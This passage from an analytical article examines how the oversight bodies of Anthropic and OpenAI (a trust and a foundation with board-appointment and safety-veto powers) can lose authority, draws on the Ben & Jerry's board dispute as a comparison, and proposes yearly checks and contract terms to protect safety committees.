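The trust still has four of the board's seven seats, but it has lost a possible ally. A director elected by investors could previously side with the trust's directors against Anthropic's managers without fear of losing the founders' support, but the founders can now replace that director. The founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, so people whom the board supervises have the main say over its other three members.

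This matters most when the trust has only three directors of its own, as it did for about five months in 2026. It also makes the employee vote on the fourth seat more important. Trustees who want to avoid a public defeat might drop a demanding candidate before employees vote. An outsider would see a full board and no contested votes, even though employees had influenced the choice.

The founders' share may also protect the trust, because public investors who dislike a safety decision usually can't win the general vote without the founders. The trust's directors also hold important posts. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and loops counts both among the trust's choices.

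Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its real authority may eventually grow. But if Christiano's estimate of the risk over the next three years is even roughly right, the trust may get that authority too late. The board also becomes staggered after the founders leave, which could slow the trust's use of its authority.

### How Ben & Jerry's owners got around its board

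The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's chose their own successors, and Fried told Gioino that they "couldn't easily be removed". As the company's owner, Unilever still had several ways to weaken them. During the dispute over Israel, it overrode their decision and froze their pay, Ben & Jerry's told a court.

In 2025 Unilever replaced Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing him for supporting the brand's political activism, and argued that it should have consulted the independent directors first. According to Gioino, Unilever had only "informed" them. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield later resigned in protest at the brand's loss of independence.

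Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, which made board chair Anuradha Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. Mittal disputed Magnum's right to do this. Nine years is a common limit for independent directors, and a board that chooses its own members can become stale. But Magnum applied the rule to people already in office, so it changed the membership of a body that was supposed to be independent of the owner.

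OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's directors, who oversaw a subsidiary whose parent controlled its money and could replace its chief executive. The Foundation and the trust appoint the directors who supervise management. But all three bodies need information and staff from the business they oversee.

### When a veto costs its holder money

If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee blocked a release, the Foundation would lose money along with OpenAI's other shareholders. A 4 percent fall in OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value, or $50 billion, would reduce the value of the Foundation's 26 percent stake by up to $13 billion, which is almost nine years of grants at its recent pace.

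Suppose the Foundation cares only about the public and each dollar of its grants does m dollars' worth of good. Let L be the loss to all shareholders from blocking a release, q the chance that the release causes a disaster, and H the resulting harm. The Foundation should block the release when the harm avoided exceeds the good its lost money would have done:

q × H > 0.26 × m × L

The table uses the $50 billion loss and the $5 trillion disaster from the Lantern example.

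| Good done by each dollar of grants | Chance of disaster above which the Foundation should block |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.26% |
| $4 | 1.04% |
| $10 | 2.6% |

Someone who counted all shareholders' losses equally with public harm would block above 1 percent. If the Foundation's directors think each dollar of grants does $1 of good, the Foundation would therefore be more cautious than that person, despite its huge stake. It would be less cautious only if they think each dollar does about $4 of good, which people who run a charity may well believe.

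The calculation probably overstates the cost, because the Foundation plans to give away less than 1 percent of its assets a year. It could lose $13 billion and still not have to cut a grant for a long time. The warrant, which rewards risk, may distort the Foundation's judgment more than the shares do.

OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts on safety issues may still let directors consider the Foundation's investment. Money for grants serves the mission, so a director could argue that protecting the value of the Foundation's shares does too. OpenAI could close this gap by stating that safety decisions must ignore the Foundation's investment gains and losses.

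The company sees the stake as a strength. Taylor wrote in 2025 that it gave the nonprofit a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The stake also discourages careless vetoes, which a body without shares can impose at no financial cost to itself.

### The case for limits on safety bodies

Some apparent losses of authority may be safeguards. Fried prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of the override that investors had in June 2026. He told Gioino that, with the override in place, the trustees could "push things in a certain direction" but not go too far. That limit would prevent a repeat of the Ben & Jerry's dispute, and the trust could still win many small concessions.

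According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic compromised because it wanted a structure that committed it to safety but still let it make profits for investors. If nobody would fund the company, even a trust with unlimited power over it might have no frontier models to oversee.

These arguments work best for decisions that can wait or have modest costs. A trust that backs down whenever investors strongly object will be weakest when stopping a release is most expensive, even if the danger is also greatest then. Fried and Reiter call the conflict between investors and mission "potentially unmanageable", and no company has yet shown over a long period that it can be managed.

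Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by their "externally verifiable behavior and results", which offers a way to judge these bodies without relying on their members' reputations.

### Yearly checks and protective terms

Not For Private Gain tried this kind of review in September 2026. It looked at 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general and could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach, and listed three as potentially broken. For the other four, it found partial compliance or couldn't yet tell. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those four.

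An outsider could repeat the review each year with a short list of checks. Each one could also have a matching contract term.

| How authority shrinks | What to check each year | Term that would resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping boards | Directors who serve only the trust or foundation | Most safety committee members have no seat at the company and no business with it |
| Missing information | Vetoes, delays and requests for evidence, and how quickly the committee learns of incidents | No release or high-risk test without written approval based on listed evidence |
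| Lack of money or staff | Oversight budget and full-time staff | A minimum budget that managers can't cut |
| Commercial contracts | New deals that limit a safety power, and consent rights waived | The safety committee must approve such deals and publish its reasons |
| Rival powers | Days that seats were vacant, and candidates whom others rejected | The remaining appointed directors cast an empty seat's vote |
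| Control over successors | New limits on who can serve | Only the trust or foundation can change the rules for its own members |
| Equity | Share of its wealth invested in the company | A separate charity holds the shares |

The number of vetoes means little by itself, so the company should also publish how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many were changed after it asked for evidence. A committee that reviewed 12 models, delayed two and obtained changes to five would probably have more real authority than one that approved all 12 unchanged.

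Vacancies are easier to measure because Anthropic, now that it is listed, must publicly report a director's departure within four business days. If one of the trust's four directors leaves, the charter could preserve the trust's majority by giving its remaining three directors one and a third votes each. They would then outvote the other three directors by four to three. The extra votes should expire after about six months, or the trustees would have little reason to fill the seat.

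Waivers are harder to find, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish the Foundation's consent to the decisions on its list. Without a published record, outsiders couldn't tell a routine consent from a major concession. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any approval it gives in connection with a public offering.

Requiring the committee's written approval before a release would best protect its real authority, but managers will want a release to count as approved if the committee doesn't respond by a deadline. An overloaded committee would then approve models it didn't understand, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. If there has to be a deadline, the countdown should start only when the committee has all the evidence on the list.
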